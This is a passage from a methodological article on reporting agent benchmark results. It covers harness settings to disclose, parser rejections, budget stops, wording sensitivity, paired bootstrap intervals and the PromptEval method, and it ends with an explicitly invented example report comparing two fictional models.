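- The interface and the chat template. Claude Sonnet 4 lost up to 47 points on MCPVerse without native calling. For an open-weight model, it helps to publish one complete input exactly as the model received it, since a list of messages doesn't show what the template added.
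- The parser and the retry rules. GPT-4o's zero on ALFWorld in Bhambri and colleagues' tests came from the parser.
- How the harness handles the conversation history, including whether it keeps earlier reasoning and what it does when the history gets too long. Those two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.
- Limits on turns, time and tokens, and what happens when a run reaches one. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's JSON replies in Fan's mathematics test ran into the length limit.
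- The model version, provider, sampling settings, number of runs and seeds. Vats and Golev used their provider's default settings and warn that these can change, so they published the ones in force at the time. Greedy decoding is no substitute for repeated runs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated one of their tests on financial tables for *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, 49% of the answers changed.
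- How the evaluator chose the prompt, including who wrote it, how many versions they tried on each model, and on which tasks. Without this, nobody can tell a typical score from the best of twenty.

Evaluators can report most of this by attaching files they already have. The main objection is that publishing these files can expose private test tasks or dangerous material. In that case, an evaluator can remove the task text and publish the rest, or show the full prompt to an auditor. Publishing a hash (a short code computed from the file) lets others confirm later that the prompt has not changed. HAL encrypts the run records on its site and provides a tool to decrypt them, so others can inspect the records but the tasks do not appear online in plain text.

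### Results to publish beside task success

Evaluators who report format compliance should also report the parser's rule, how many replies the parser rejected, and how many runs ended because of a rejection. In Wang and colleagues' robot tests, the number of rejected replies alone would have made Qwen3.8-Max look much worse than it was.

Call frequency shows whether a model failed to use a tool or failed after using it. It is most useful when the evaluator separates tasks that need a tool from tasks that don't, because otherwise a model that calls a tool on every task would look ideal. Anthropic also advises testing both where a behavior should occur and where it shouldn't.

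Evaluators should separately report the number of budget stops, which are runs that ended at a limit on turns, time or tokens. In Vats and Golev's results for OpenHands-SDK, 8 of 50 runs with one model and 9 of 50 with the other reached the turn limit, but the table of failure types shows only 6 for each because runs that also crashed were counted in another category.

The fourth result is the score under each of several wordings. An average alone would hide a wording that reverses the ranking.

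### Comparing two models under several wordings

The evaluator should run both models on the same tasks and analyze the differences task by task. Suppose model A solves 120 of 200 tasks and model B solves 110. If each model ran on a separate sample of tasks, the 95% margin around A's five-point lead would be about 9.7 points either way. Suppose instead that both ran on the same tasks, and that both solved 98, A alone solved 22 and B alone solved 12. The models then differ on only 34 tasks, and the margin shrinks to 5.7 points without any extra runs, though the lead could still be due to chance.

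With several wordings and repeated runs, a bootstrap over tasks is a simple way to get the intervals:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, take all of its results together, for both models and every wording and run.
3. Calculate the difference between the models under each wording, the average difference, and the wording spread.
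4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Keeping each task's results together preserves the pairing.

The wording spread needs extra care because random variation makes it positive even if wording has no effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested their bootstrap on simulated data in which the spread was the same under two conditions. In one comparison, the false positive rate was 12% instead of the intended 5%. Correcting for the number of comparisons reduced it to 3.5%. They treat differences in spread as exploratory and any spread below 5 points as zero. Evaluators can also run one wording as many times as there are wordings to see how large a spread appears by chance.

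None of this says much about wordings that the evaluator didn't try. The bootstrap draws new tasks but always uses the same wordings, so its intervals show what might happen with other tasks. Suppose a fraction q of all reasonable wordings would reverse the ranking. The chance that five randomly chosen wordings all miss them is

(1 − q)^5

If q, the probability that a wording produces a reversal, is 0.2, the chance of seeing no reversal in five wordings is about one in three. When five wordings show no reversal, q could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 wordings without a reversal. These figures are optimistic, because evaluators usually write the wordings themselves, and one person's rewordings tend to resemble each other.

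### A cheaper estimate over many prompts

Running 59 wordings in full is too expensive for most agent benchmarks. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a cheaper method, PromptEval, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. The evaluator writes many prompt templates but runs only a small share of the possible combinations of template and task. A statistical model then estimates the rest. In its basic form, the chance of success with template i on task j is

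P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

Here θ_i measures how well template i works, and β_j measures how hard task j is. A template with θ = 1 succeeds 73% of the time on a task with β = 0 and 27% of the time on one with β = 2. Because every run provides information about both a template and a task, results from one template help estimate the others. The method can also use features of the templates to share information between similar ones. To score a template, it combines the observed results with predictions for the missing ones. The evaluator can then report the median or 5th percentile score across templates instead of the score from a single template.

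Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three sets of language tasks without tools. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it accurately estimated how scores were distributed over 100 templates using as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. Running every combination of template and question would have taken 50 times as much.

Agent benchmarks are harder because they have far fewer tasks. With 200 tasks and 100 templates, the same relative budget is 400 runs, or four per template. Four runs provide very little information about a template, so the estimate would depend heavily on the statistical model. That model also assumes a template multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. A wording that discourages tool calls violates this assumption because it causes failures on tasks that need a lookup but doesn't affect the others.

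PromptEval still seems worth trying when an evaluator can do more runs. Instead of running five templates on all 200 tasks, the evaluator could spread the same 1,000 runs over 100 templates, with ten runs each. This gives a less precise score for any one template but a much better idea of how scores vary across templates. Two models being compared should run on the same combinations of template and task.

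### An example report

Everything in this example is invented, including the models (Alder and Birch), the benchmark and the results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model completes more shop tasks with the same instructions? |
| Tasks | 200 test tasks; 40 separate tasks for developing prompts |
| System prompt and tools | Full text of the prompt and 15 tool descriptions attached; identical for both models |
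| Demonstrations | None |
| Interface | Native function calling. Alder through its developer's service; Birch self-hosted with its developer's chat template and the matching parser |
| Parser and retries | Text before a call is allowed. One error message and retry; a second malformed reply in a row ends the run |
| History | Complete, including earlier reasoning |
| Limits | 30 actions, 10 minutes, 4,096 tokens per reply; a stopped run counts as a failure |
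| Sampling | Temperature 0.7; three runs per task and wording. Seeds 1 to 3 for Birch; Alder's service accepts none |
| Simulated customer | Same model and prompt in every run; prompt attached |
| Choice of prompt | 12 candidates tried on the 40 development tasks; the one with the best average over both models became wording 1 |
| Other wordings | Four rewordings, written before any test run |
| Model check | Logs show no rerouted requests |

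Success and call frequency are in percent, and differences are in percentage points. Every task requires at least one lookup.

| Wording | Alder | Birch | Alder minus Birch (95% interval) | Alder's call frequency | Birch's call frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 58.5 | +4.5 (−0.2 to +9.1) | 97 | 95 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | +2.5 (−2.0 to +7.2) | 96 | 95 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 57.0 | +5.5 (+0.8 to +10.0) | 98 | 94 |
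| 4, ends "Reply with the result only" | 54.0 | 58.0 | −4.0 (−8.9 to +0.7) | 83 | 94 |
| 5 | 62.0 | 58.5 | +3.5 (−1.0 to +7.9) | 97 | 95 |
| Average | 60.6 | 58.2 | +2.4 (−1.1 to +5.9) | 94 | 95 |

The wording spread is 9.5 points. Five repeats of wording 1 gave a spread of 4.0.

| Other results | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that the parser accepted | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| Runs ended by malformed replies | 0.2% | 1.4% |
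| Runs stopped by a limit | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Success with each model's own best candidate prompt | 63.0% | 62.0% |

An evaluator who had used only wording 3 would have reported a clear win for Alder, but its lead over all five wordings is small enough to be chance. Birch scores higher under wording 4, where Alder skips the lookup in 17% of runs. Removing one sentence would probably fix the skipping. If the five wordings were a random sample from a normal distribution, the difference under a new wording could be anywhere from −9.0 to +13.8 points. Tuning the prompts also nearly eliminates Alder's lead, because Birch's best candidate prompt was not the shared one.

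The limits could affect scores as much as the prompt does. If every stopped run would have succeeded with more time, Birch would average 63.2% and Alder 62.1%. The evaluator could test this by rerunning those tasks with higher limits.
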